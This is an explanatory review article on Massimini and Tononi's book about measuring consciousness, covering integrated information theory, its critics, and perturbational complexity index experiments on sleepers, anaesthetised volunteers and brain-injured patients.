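# "Sizing up Consciousness" by Marcello Massimini and Giulio Tononi

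## The book, its question and its reviewers

*Sizing up Consciousness* (2018) is a short popular book by two Italian neuroscientists, Marcello Massimini and Giulio Tononi, about how to measure a system's capacity for consciousness, meaning its ability to have any experience at all, whatever it perceives, says or does. They want a measure that works even on someone who cannot speak or move, and they look for it in how the brain responds to direct stimulation. By consciousness they mean what vanishes in dreamless sleep and returns when we wake or dream. This definition by example suits their purpose because it gives them clear cases of presence and absence for testing a measure. It is less helpful for an octopus, which cannot tell us whether it was dreaming.

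Massimini trained as a physician, took a doctorate in neurophysiology and worked for a time with the Coma Science Group in Liège, Belgium. He is now professor of physiology at the University of Milan and, as Cerati notes in *Italian research that measures invisible consciousness*, a senior fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Tononi is a psychiatrist who directs the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness. He proposed integrated information theory (IIT), according to which a physical system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. The two are not neutral about the field, because the book's guiding theory is Tononi's and much of its evidence comes from their own experiments.

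Baldini & Castoldi of Milan published the Italian original, *Nulla di più grande* ("Nothing greater"), in September 2013. Oxford University Press published Frances Andersen's English translation, 212 pages in nine chapters, on 21 June 2018. It is unclear whether Massimini and Tononi revised the text in between. The record of the Italian book kept by SEPS, an Italian body that supports the translation of scholarly books, lists the English volume as a translation and mentions no changes. The subtitle changed from "the secret of consciousness and its measurement" in Italian to the more cautious "towards an objective measure" in English. Oxford's abstract is equally cautious, calling the project "a preliminary attempt" at a general rule.

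In the first chapter, a medical student holds a brain. The second discusses philosophers' doubts that anyone will ever explain the mind in physical terms. The third covers anaesthesia and coma in the hospital, and the fourth covers puzzles about the brain, such as why consciousness fades in deep sleep although cortical neurons stay active. Chapter five sets out IIT. Massimini and Tononi then apply it to the brain's anatomy in chapter six, turn it into a practical measurement on sleepers, anaesthetised volunteers and patients in chapter seven, and ask what it implies for animals and machines in chapter eight. The ninth chapter, "A universe in your hand", returns to the student.

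### A brain in the hand

Massimini was once that student, and he describes his first autopsy in an Italian lecture, *Complessità e coscienza*. The organs of the chest and abdomen were messier and less colourful than the textbook plates. Then the pathologist sawed through the skull, cut the nerves holding the brain in place and handed it to the nearest student, who passed it on. Each student could inspect it as they had just inspected the liver and the spleen, or stop and consider that a few hours earlier this damp kilo and a half had contained everything that somebody knew, remembered and dreamt. Massimini recalls feeling vertigo and wondering what was so special about this object.

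The student tries some answers, and they fail. The brain generates electrical signals, but so does the heart. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, but the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the skull and helps to coordinate movement, has more than the rest of the brain, and people who lose it stay conscious. Contact with the world also fails as an answer, because a dreaming brain, cut off from the senses, produces a world by itself.

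The lecture and the book both compare this scene to the Apollo astronauts' first sight of the Earth from the Moon. Jim Lovell found that he could hide the whole planet behind his thumb. James Irwin watched it shrink to the size of a marble. They already knew that the Earth was round and small, but now they saw it from far enough away to feel it. Massimini thinks we take consciousness for granted, as we do the Earth, because we are inside it. Weighing a brain in the palm is his way of getting outside it. On the last page of the book, in a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, the student has become protective and "would like to shield the weakest flames", the minds that are struggling to wake or fading out.

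Besides setting the mood, the scene shifts the question from "How could matter ever feel anything?", which gives an experimenter nothing to do, to "What does this lump have that the liver and the cerebellum lack?" The second question compares physical objects, and experimenters can make such comparisons in a laboratory. Vertigo is no evidence that the answer is a single property, or one that anybody can measure, so the rest of the book has to support those claims.

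It also has to deal with the zombie argument. A philosophical zombie is a creature physically identical to a human being but without any experience. It pulls its hand from a hot stove and screams, but feels no pain. No medical examination or psychological test could tell it from a person. Some philosophers, most famously David Chalmers, argue that if we can coherently conceive of such a creature, a complete physical description of a human being does not logically entail that the human being is conscious. Massimini's lecture pairs this argument with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey, and so still does not know what it is like to see a colour.

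The book's second chapter, *Zombies and Dolls*, adds two more kinds of zombie. Digital zombies are machines that behave like us, or simulations that copy the brain's inner workings. Inner zombies are structures in our own brains, such as the cerebellum, that do complicated work but, as far as anyone can tell, don't contribute to experience.

Massimini grants that the philosophers' arguments are logically defensible, but complains that, in the long run, they weigh down and blur the instinct to understand. This does not answer Chalmers, but it is easier to defend as a decision about where to begin, for a reason Massimini leaves mostly implicit. A zombie, by definition, has the same brain as a conscious person, so no measurement could identify one, and no doctor will ever need to. Two patients who lie equally still do have different brains, and researchers can start finding out which differences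 go with experience without settling whether the link between brain and experience is a logical necessity or merely a law of nature. A measure obtained this way may show who is conscious without explaining why anyone is.

### Patients who cannot answer

Massimini also has an ethical reason for moving on. Intensive care now keeps alive many people who would once have died of their brain injuries, and somebody has to judge which of them are conscious.

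A severe injury usually leads first to coma, which D'Angiulli, in *Levels of Consciousness*, defines as "unarousable unconsciousness". The eyes stay closed even when a doctor stimulates the patient. Coma rarely lasts more than a few weeks before the patient's brain either dies or recovers enough for the eyes to open. If the eyes open but the patient shows only reflex behaviour, doctors call the condition a vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Such patients seem to wake and sleep in cycles but show no sign of purpose or awareness. According to *Disorders of Consciousness* (2015), the state counts as persistent after three weeks. It counts as permanent after a year if the cause was trauma, or after three months if it was something else, such as lack of oxygen.

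Some patients progress to the minimally conscious state, in which they show slight or fluctuating signs of voluntary behaviour but still cannot communicate reliably. They leave this state when they regain some working way of communicating, with or without words. A few people come out of coma straight into locked-in syndrome, in which they are fully conscious but almost totally paralysed, often able to make only vertical eye movements.

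These conditions are defined separately, but in practice doctors distinguish the vegetative state from the others by what the patient does, because behaviour is how we generally judge whether other people are conscious. Massimini calls this habit rather superficial and offers REM sleep as a counterexample. During REM sleep, when our dreams are most vivid, we are conscious even though we are cut off from our surroundings and unable to move. A patient with a brain injury might be conscious in the same way for years.

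In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that the worry was real. Their patient was a young woman whose doctors had declared her to be in a persistent vegetative state after a traumatic brain injury. Some months later the researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks activity across the brain, and asked her sometimes to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through her home. She could make no purposeful movement and had a large lesion in her frontal cortex, but each instruction produced its own pattern of brain activity, indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same thing. Months of careful clinical examination had not revealed that she could understand and follow instructions.

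Passing this test is strong evidence that a patient is conscious, but failing it is very weak evidence that they are not. To pass, a patient has to hear the instruction, understand it, want to comply and keep up the mental effort long enough for the scan. Someone with aphasia may not understand the words, and someone with akinetic mutism, a condition in which the drive to act or speak disappears, may understand them perfectly and do nothing. Massimini adds catatonic depression and damage to the brain's dopamine system as other reasons a conscious patient might fail, and according to the same Goodreads reader, the book adds confusion and movement in the scanner. About 90% of minimally conscious patients fail, according to the lecture, even though their behaviour has already shown some awareness.

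In his lecture, Massimini puts the rate of misdiagnosis at up to 43%. In his slides for Mondadori Education's *Lezioni di scienze* (2021), he gives 40% and credits the figure to Majerus and colleagues, who published in 2005. That was before the tennis study, so the errors behind the 40% were presumably failures to notice small signs of awareness that a more careful bedside examination would have caught. Better examinations could prevent many of these errors without any theory of consciousness.

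Patients like Owen's are a different group, and a later study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, comes closer to counting them. Its researchers first examined people with a structured bedside scale, then tested whether they followed commands in an MRI scanner, on EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or on both. Of 241 people who gave no visible response to commands, 60, or a quarter, responded in their brain activity. This figure doesn't update the 40%, because some of the 241 had already been diagnosed as minimally conscious. Although the brain tests can find hidden consciousness, they also miss many people who are visibly conscious. Of 112 people who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 did so in the brain tests.

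Massimini and Tononi propose an index of consciousness that measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, without requiring the patient to understand, make an effort or move. They also want such a measure because judging by behaviour can lead us to think a machine is conscious when it isn't, because it answers every question.

### Reception

Reviews of the book are scarce. The best-known is in *Choice*, a magazine that reviews academic books for librarians, which rated it "Essential" for all readers and said it would be hard to find a better introduction to the neuroscience of consciousness. Oxford University Press quotes this praise in its publicity with an ellipsis in the middle, so the excerpt may leave out the reviewer's reservations. As an introduction to the field, however, the book is partial, because it argues for one contested theory.

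Macrì (2014) gave the Italian edition a page in the journal of Italy's national health institute, calling it "outstanding" in *Book reviews, notes and comments*. He likened its structure to an hourglass, with a broad question that narrows to exact experiments and widens again into general conclusions. He also compared Massimini and Tononi's task with Darwin's, which was to find the idea that united existing observations, and thought they had succeeded. He expressed no reservations, but his verdict is hard to weigh because he declined to describe the theory, so as not to spoil the reader's excitement. The book's theme was also presented at public events in Italy, such as Massimini's talk at the 2014 Festival della Mente.

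The criticism comes from ordinary readers. On Goodreads, about four in five of the 90 ratings give the book four or five stars, but the written comments are more mixed. The longest comment is also the most detailed account of the English text, and its writer complains of typographical errors, repetition and a style that shifts abruptly between easy prose and needless anatomical jargon. Another reader finds the mathematics far less rigorous than Massimini and Tononi suggest and doubts that the theory has predicted anything new.

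Two objections are more fundamental. One reader accepts the index as a good marker of wakefulness but denies that it has anything to do with experience. Wakefulness is the wrong word, because Massimini and Tononi built their measure to distinguish a vegetative patient, who is awake, from a dreamer, who is not. The rest of the objection is the zombie problem again, which the book leaves unresolved. The other objection comes from a reader of the Italian edition who signs as Makomai and argues that a measure of consciousness needs a threshold below which consciousness is absent, and that it is not obvious how to set one. Without a threshold, even a single photodiode, an electronic part that registers only light or dark, has a little consciousness.

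## The theory: consciousness as integrated information

The photodiode that troubles Makomai comes from IIT itself. Tononi built the theory to explain why consciousness goes with only some brain matter and some brain states. In his lecture, Massimini reduces the problem to three paradoxes, about the cerebellum, deep sleep and dreams. Oxford University Press mentions all three subjects in its description of the book.

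### Three puzzles

The medical student already knew that people who lose the cerebellum stay conscious. According to Massimini, their experience remains as rich and intense as before. This is surprising because the cerebellum looks as sophisticated as the cerebral cortex. It receives sights, sounds and touch and sends out motor commands. Massimini says the cerebellum has 80 billion neurons and the cortex 30 billion, but both figures are too high. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who dissolved four human brains and counted the cell nuclei, reported about 69 billion and 16 billion in 2009. Tononi uses these lower figures in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The lower figures strengthen the argument because they give the cerebellum more than four times as many neurons as the cortex.

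The amount of neural firing can't determine whether we are conscious. Researchers used to think that consciousness vanished in sleep because the brain switched off, but even in the deepest NREM sleep neurons can be more active than is typical of waking, and an unconscious brain is hyperactive during a generalised epileptic seizure. Synchrony was another candidate, because distant groups of neurons fire together about 40 times a second when we recognise something like a face. But fast, synchronous rhythms can also persist under anaesthesia, in seizures and in coma.

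Dreams are the remaining puzzle, because a dreaming brain is conscious while cut off from the world. It must therefore have whatever physical property goes with consciousness.

### The photodiode and the camera

Tononi looks for that property by starting from experience. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he asks us to imagine facing a blank screen that switches on and off, and saying "light" or "dark" each time. A photodiode next to us beeps when the screen lights up. It distinguishes light from dark as well as we do, but presumably sees nothing.

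Tononi thinks the difference between a person and the photodiode lies in how many alternatives each rules out. Information, in the standard sense, measures this. Learning which of N equally likely outcomes occurred gives log2 N bits, so a coin toss gives 1 bit and the roll of a die about 2.59. The photodiode has two states, so it generates 1 bit. A person who sees a plain bright screen generates an enormous amount of information, because they rule out darkness and also every frame of every film that could be made, each of which would have caused a different experience.

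A large repertoire of states can't be enough for consciousness, though. The sensor of an idealised one-megapixel camera has a million photodiodes and 2^1,000,000 possible states. It too would enter a different state for every film frame, but Tononi writes that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. He points out that the photodiodes don't affect each other, so the camera would work exactly as before if you cut the chip into a million pieces. By contrast, Massimini and Tononi both believe that cutting a brain can split one consciousness into two. They cite patients whose surgeons severed the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million fibres between the hemispheres.

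From this Tononi concludes that consciousness requires both differentiation and integration. The system must have many possible states, and it must not be divisible into independent parts. The thought experiments make this idea attractive but don't establish it, because people differ from cameras in many ways and Tononi has picked out two. He also relies on our intuition that a camera feels nothing, which becomes a problem for him later.

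### Calculating Φ

Φ is meant to capture both conditions in one number. In the 2004 version, you divide a system into two parts, A and B. You replace A's output with random noise, so that A takes on all its possible states equally often, and measure how much of the resulting variety in B is due to A. Tononi calls this the effective information from A to B. You then do the same from B to A, add the two results, and repeat the process for every way of dividing the system in two. Φ is the effective information across the division where the parts affect each other least.

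Suppose the system has two units, each of which can be 0 or 1, and each copies the other's last state. If you set A at random, B becomes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, entirely because of A, so A's effect on B is 1 bit. B has the same effect on A, which adds another bit. There is only one way to cut a pair, so Φ = 1 + 1 = 2 bits. If the two units ignore each other, randomising one makes no difference to the other, and Φ = 0.

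If two of these copying pairs are not connected to each other, each pair still has a Φ of 2 bits, but the four units together have a Φ of 0, because a cut between the pairs severs no connections. Tononi would call each pair a *complex*, a set of units with Φ above zero that isn't part of a larger set with higher Φ. He regards complexes as the subjects of experience, so there would be two tiny subjects and no joint one.

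Cutting a single unit off a large network always severs little information, because one unit can't hold much. To correct for this, Tononi divides the effective information across each cut by the most that the smaller part could hold, and takes the cut with the lowest result as the weakest link. Φ is the effective information across that cut before this division.

Φ measures how a system would respond to every possible disturbance, so it depends on what the system could do as well as what it is doing. Tononi concludes that a brain whose neurons were all silent but ready to respond would be conscious, perhaps of nothing happening. By the same reasoning, if electrodes made every neuron in a brain fire exactly as yours are firing now, but the connections between the neurons were blocked, that brain would not be conscious.

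### Later versions

Tononi and his colleagues have redefined Φ several times. *Qualia* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009) calculated it for a system's current state, based on how far that state narrows down what the system was doing a moment earlier. In version 3.0 of the theory, published in 2014, Tononi's group considered possible effects as well as causes. They also derived the requirements for a conscious system from "axioms", properties they take every experience to have, such as unity and definite borders.

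The changes affect even a system of two units. If A drives B but B has no effect on A, the 2004 formula gives 1 bit, while version 3.0 gives zero because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, a conscious system now needs feedback loops. In the 2004 version, one neuron could also belong to several complexes at once, and two surgically separated hemispheres still shared a faint joint complex through the structures beneath them. Tononi has since ruled out such overlap by counting only the set with the highest integrated information. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that gradually weakening the corpus callosum would at some point suddenly turn one mind into two.

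*Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes version 4.0 of the theory, which uses two quantities. φs identifies which set of units forms a complex, and Φ measures how much consciousness the complex has. Φ adds up the irreducible causes and effects that every subset of units specifies ("distinctions") and all the overlaps among them ("relations"). A complex of n two-state units can have up to 2^n − 1 distinctions and 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations. For five units, the maximum is 31 distinctions and about 2.1 billion relations.

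Nobody can do this calculation for a brain. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* that even the search for the weakest link takes exponentially longer as a system grows. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide 100 units in two. Faster methods exist for some simplified measures, but neuroscientists also lack a complete wiring diagram of the human brain, and they don't know whether the units should be neurons, groups of neurons or something else, or how long a time step should be. Massimini and Tononi's index is therefore a stand-in for Φ, and good results for the index don't show that any particular formula for Φ is right.

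The formula may not be final, either. Tononi and Boly say the measure of information underlying version 4.0 is the only one that satisfies their requirements, but in 2026 *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* modified φs again.

### How the theory answers the puzzles

According to IIT, the cerebellum resembles the camera because it consists of many small modules that work in parallel and hardly communicate. It has no long-distance connections between modules and nothing like a corpus callosum. The thalamocortical system, meaning the cortex, the thalamus and the connections between them, combines highly specialised areas with dense links among them. Tononi illustrated the contrast with simulations. The networks he found with the highest Φ were ones in which each unit had its own pattern of connections but could reach every other unit. A network of three tightly connected modules of eight units broke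 up into three separate complexes of 20 bits each. Adding more neurons in this arrangement would create more complexes without making any of them larger.

In deep sleep the wiring stays the same, but the neurons respond differently. About once a second, cortical neurons switch together between firing and silence. If something disturbs them, they soon fall silent whatever the disturbance was, so they have fewer distinct responses, and the effects don't travel far. Tononi offers a similar explanation for seizures, in which neurons fire so hard and uniformly that inputs make little difference.

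Tononi explains dreaming by arguing that the senses and muscles are not part of the complex. In his simulations, adding or removing input and output pathways barely changed the Φ of the main complex. This fits the fact that people who lose their retinas as adults still dream in pictures, and it also explains why locked-in patients are conscious. In REM sleep, cortical neurons stay close to their firing threshold, ready to respond to one another, much as they do in waking.

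Covering all three cases with one idea is impressive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real cortex or cerebellum, so the arguments rest on the general pattern of the wiring. Tononi also knew about the cerebellum, sleep and dreams when he designed the theory. The sleeping brain's response to a magnetic pulse is better evidence, because the experiments were still under way in 2004 and later showed the breakdown he expected.

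### Aaronson's circuits

The theory's explanation of why the cerebellum lacks consciousness is of limited use if its formula also implies that things without consciousness have it. In 2014 Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, described a circuit that takes a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at a series of points. CD and DVD players do something similar to correct errors. Each output depends on all the inputs, so however you divide the system, each part strongly affects the other. Aaronson calculated that a version of this circuit has a Φ equal to half of all the information it can hold. With a long enough list, perhaps 10^14 numbers, its Φ exceeds any plausible figure for a human brain. Circuits in which each output depends on only a few inputs can have a similarly high Φ.

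He also found a flaw in the 2004 correction for uneven cuts. In his original circuit every cut tied for weakest, which left Φ undefined. He fixed this by duplicating half of the outputs, which made the circuit less integrated in any ordinary sense but gave it a definite and very large Φ. Later versions could repair this flaw. The main objection is harder to avoid, since it requires only a simple system whose parts all affect one another.

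Tononi replied with a 14-page essay in which he accepted the conclusion and went further. He said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, simple components that each check whether two inputs differ, would be conscious if it were large enough. He argued that we should judge a theory by how well it explains what we know about, for example, the cerebellum and dreamless sleep, rather than by intuition, because people once found it obvious that the Sun circled the Earth. To make the grid seem less absurd, he pointed out that even a blank wall looks structured to us, with every point to the left or right of others, near them or far away. He thinks something physical must account for that structure, and that a grid does. Tononi and Boly have since developed this into an account of why space feels extended, and note that much of the visual cortex is laid out as a grid.

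Aaronson was not persuaded. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he wrote, we would replace the thermometer, because boiling water and ice are part of what we mean by hot and cold. He thought that people and walls are likewise part of what we mean by conscious and unconscious. He also asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum is unconscious. Perhaps it has a rich experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report. If we can dismiss that idea as implausible, he argued, we can also dismiss the idea that the grid is conscious. He added that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, but under IIT a line of gates has almost no Φ.

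The charge of a double standard seems right to me​‌‍ to be the strongest part of this reply.

Tononi's argument that a camera isn't conscious began from the intuition that cameras feel nothing, so he can't easily dismiss the same intuition about the grid. Still, Aaronson disputes only the claim that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. He allows that it might be necessary, and that looking for integrated information could be a decent rule of thumb for finding the conscious parts of a brain. Comparing human brains requires little more than that.

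### The adversarial test and the charge of pseudoscience

IIT also has rivals within neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Tononi expects consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, where the wiring is more grid-like. The Cogitate Consortium (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Advocates of both, including Tononi and the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene, agreed on the predictions in advance.

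The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces, objects and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, with magnetic sensors around the head and with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. If IIT was right, areas at the back of the cortex should stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image remained. If workspace theory was right, the prefrontal cortex should respond with a burst when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

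The results only partly matched each theory's predictions. Activity in parts of the visual cortex lasted as long as the image, as IIT's supporters expected, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony they had also predicted. This counts against IIT, though not decisively, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about anatomy. The burst at the end that workspace theory predicted was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of what people saw. The researchers didn't calculate Φ, and since everyone in the study was awake and could see the images, it reveals little about how to tell a conscious brain from an unconscious one, which is the book's concern.

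When researchers announced the first results in June 2023, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2023) called them inconclusive, but some news reports described IIT as a leading or well-established theory. This angered the neuroscientist Megan Peters, and her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest, according to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg. That September, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*, the critics objected that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory, and that IIT might imply that even plants are slightly conscious.

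The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that IIT's core claims can't be tested even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness depends on what a system computes. Gomez-Marin and Seth examined the charge against IIT critically in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

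The theory's advocates have published predictions in advance and co-authored a paper reporting that one of them failed, so "pseudoscience" is a poor description of it. But the critics are right that such experiments don't test the claim that consciousness *is* integrated information. Tononi and Boly accept that the evidence has to come from adults who can report their experiences, and that anything beyond them is inference. Researchers can ask a volunteer who wakes from anaesthesia whether there was a dream, but they can never check Tononi's claim about a grid of logic gates in this way.

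## The experiments: measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse

Massimini and Tononi's own experiments began with volunteers who could fall asleep or go under anaesthesia and later say whether they had experienced anything. Since nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, the researchers needed to record something that, like Φ, depends on both integration and differentiation.

To find out whether the parts of a brain form a whole, you have to disturb one part and see whether the others change. Recording brain activity isn't enough, because when two areas fire in step, one may be influencing the other or something else may be driving both. In his lecture, Massimini points out that all the clocks in the world can show the same time without forming one system, since stopping one doesn't affect the others.

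Recordings can also mislead about differentiation. The static on an untuned television is extremely varied, but its dots are unrelated to one another. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, similarly points out that muscle activity, electrical noise and isolated groups of neurons can all make a spontaneous EEG recording look complex. Researchers can cancel out most of the activity the pulse didn't cause by delivering the same pulse a couple of hundred times and averaging the recordings.

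### From a pulse to a number

The technique, TMS-EEG, combines a magnetic stimulator with electrodes on the scalp. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review whose many authors include Massimini, describes the equipment. A current of about 5,000 amperes runs through a coil for a few hundred microseconds. The resulting magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the cortex just beneath, which makes neurons there fire directly, bypassing the senses. Their signals travel along whatever connections still work, and the electrodes, 60 of them in Casali's study, record the effects millisecond by millisecond. A navigation system based on the person's own brain scan keeps the coil over the same spot.

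Massimini expected three kinds of response. If the cortex has broken up into separate modules, the activity should stay near the coil and soon die out. If every area is connected to every other in the same way, activity should spread everywhere, but all areas should switch on and off together. Only a brain that is both integrated and differentiated should produce a widespread and varied response, with distant areas responding at different times and in different ways.

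The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how hard the brain's response is to compress, in the sense that a computer compresses a file when it zips it. Researchers first estimate which points on the cortex produced the signals at the scalp, then use a statistical test to pick out activity too strong to be chance. They write the result as a matrix with a row for each point on the cortex and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds or so. Each entry is 1 if that point was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it wasn't.

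Next, an algorithm devised by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv counts the distinct patterns in the matrix. It reads the digits as one long string and starts a new pattern whenever it has reached a stretch that it can't copy from earlier in the string. Compare two strings of 16 digits:

- 0101010101010101 splits into 0, 1 and 01010101010101. After the first two digits, everything is repetition, so there are 3 patterns.
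- 0001101001000101 splits into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101, which makes 6 patterns.

Finally, researchers normalise the count. If c is the number of patterns, L the length of the string and p the proportion of 1s, then

PCI = c × log2 L / (L × H), where H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

H is largest when half the digits are 1s. Dividing by H makes the score depend less on how much of the cortex responded and more on how the activity was arranged. For a very long random string, the score approaches 1. Our two strings give 0.75 and 1.57, which are too high because the formula works well only for long strings.

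One of Casali's volunteers shows why the compression matters. This person scored 0.51 while awake. In NREM sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief, local response, and the score fell to 0.21. A much stronger pulse then set off a slow wave across much of the sleeping cortex, but the response was uniform, so the score was still only 0.23.

### Sleep and anaesthesia

Massimini, Tononi and colleagues published the first of these sleep experiments in *Science* in 2005, before PCI existed. They stimulated the right premotor cortex, towards the front of the brain, in six people as they passed from waking into deep NREM sleep. While the six were awake, activity moved between distant areas for up to 300 milliseconds. In NREM sleep, the area under the coil still responded strongly, but the activity didn't spread. Other work by the group found that widespread, varied responses return in REM sleep.

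Those results were pictures that somebody had to interpret. Casali's team, which included Massimini and Tononi, scored 208 recording sessions from 52 people on a single scale, partly by reanalysing earlier recordings.

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
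| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

In healthy people, PCI scores for waking and unconsciousness are far apart, and neither the place nor the strength of the stimulation significantly changed waking scores. The gap almost disappears among patients, where the highest vegetative score was 0.31 and the lowest minimally conscious score was 0.32. The evidence on dreaming came from only one person in the study, who had a PCI score of 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

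The paper came out in August 2013, a month before the book's Italian edition. The main studies that followed appeared from 2015 onwards, too late for that edition, though some preceded the English translation.

To study more people who dream while unresponsive, Simone Sarasso, Massimini and colleagues anaesthetised 18 volunteers with propofol, xenon or ketamine in 2015. All three drugs made people unresponsive, but those given ketamine later described long, vivid dreams, while the others reported nothing. The brain's responses to the pulse were simple under propofol and xenon but complex under ketamine, much as in waking. The simple responses were of the two kinds Massimini had expected, local under propofol and widespread but uniform under xenon. This is some of the best evidence for PCI, because the brain responses matched people's reports of experience even though all 18 were unresponsive.

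### At the bedside

Mario Rosanova, Massimini and colleagues had already tried the technique on patients in 2012. Casali's study reused recordings from 12 of them, five vegetative, five minimally conscious and two locked-in. According to Massimini's lecture, the vegetative patients' brains responded like those of sleepers, while the others' brains responded in widespread, complex ways. Aldo Ragazzoni's team found a similar but less clear contrast. The review *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* (2023) reports that minimally conscious patients often had more complex responses than vegetative patients, but less complex responses than healthy people.

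Massimini describes one of Rosanova's patients, a woman who had spent four weeks in a coma after a road accident, then opened her eyes but showed only automatic movements. Her first response to the pulse was simple and local. Ten days later she seemed for a moment to follow her daughter with her eyes, but she didn't do it again and her diagnosis stayed the same. The researchers measured her again and found the response of a conscious brain. Seven days later she began reaching towards her bedside table, and the doctors found her holding a photograph of her grandchildren. She could now follow commands and nod or shake her head to answer questions.

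The case is striking, but it doesn't prove she was conscious at the second measurement. Her brain may have regained its complex responses some days before she regained experience. If her glance at her daughter was deliberate, her behaviour had also already begun to change.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) ran the largest test, reported in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They set a threshold using 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate and so confirm whether they had been conscious. A PCI of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error. Choosing the threshold to fit this group makes it look more accurate than it would on new people, but no threshold could have worked perfectly if the scores had overlapped.

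The researchers then applied the measure to patients who couldn't communicate. It identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%. That is far better than the tennis test, which most such patients fail. Nine of 43 vegetative patients (21%) also scored above the threshold.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same threshold. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients and four of the 11 vegetative patients scored high. The two people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses, but one of them was Casarotto, so this valuable replication wasn't fully independent.

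Massimini says in his lecture that high scores in vegetative patients predict clear signs of consciousness, but the follow-up results are less consistent. Casarotto's team knew the outcomes of eight high scorers, six of whom progressed to the minimally conscious state. In Moscow, only one of three did. These numbers are too small to tell whether the two groups really differed.

PCI also doesn't seem to measure how much consciousness a patient has. In Moscow, a minimally conscious patient with very limited behaviour had the highest score, 0.61, while a patient who had recovered the ability to communicate scored 0.52. Massimini warns that the scale is not a precise consciousness meter, and presents it as a way to detect a capacity for consciousness when there is no outward sign of one.

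In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) linked low scores to a tendency of cortical neurons to fall silent soon after the pulse, as they do in deep sleep. Massimini hopes doctors may eventually be able to reverse this tendency in patients whose cortex is largely intact.

### Trusting the scale

Nobody can check directly whether PCI is right about a patient who can't communicate, so Massimini (2016), in *The Distribution of Consciousness*, proposes testing the measure in stages. Researchers first try it on people who can report their experience, either at once or after waking, and check that it is high when they were conscious and low when they weren't. These tests include difficult cases, such as dreaming and ketamine. Researchers then try the measure on brain-injured patients who can still give some sign of awareness.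 If it passes these tests, they apply it to patients who give no sign and "just trust it". He adds that the next experiments could still prove the measure wrong.

We reason in much the same way about other people's minds, and the argument is good, but the cases it relies on are less certain than they look. The midazolam recordings that Casali's team reanalysed came from an earlier experiment, in which researchers gave volunteers the drug until they stopped responding. Casali's team counted these volunteers as unconscious because they didn't respond, which is the behavioural standard Massimini wants to replace. Asking people afterwards is better, but midazolam impairs memory, and a sleeper can also forget a dream. Some volunteers in the unconscious group may therefore have had experiences that they couldn't recall. If so, someone with a low score can still be having experiences, though high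 scores would be no less trustworthy.

High scores have a different problem, which is that we don't know how often permanently unconscious patients get them. Such patients couldn't be used to calibrate the scale, because they never wake up to report that they experienced nothing. The unconscious people who were used were asleep or under anaesthesia, and the early sample was small. None of the 24 in Casali's study scored above 0.31, but even if 12% of such people scored high, a group of that size would include none of them about one time in 20. Casarotto's benchmark was larger, but it couldn't include permanently unconscious patients either.

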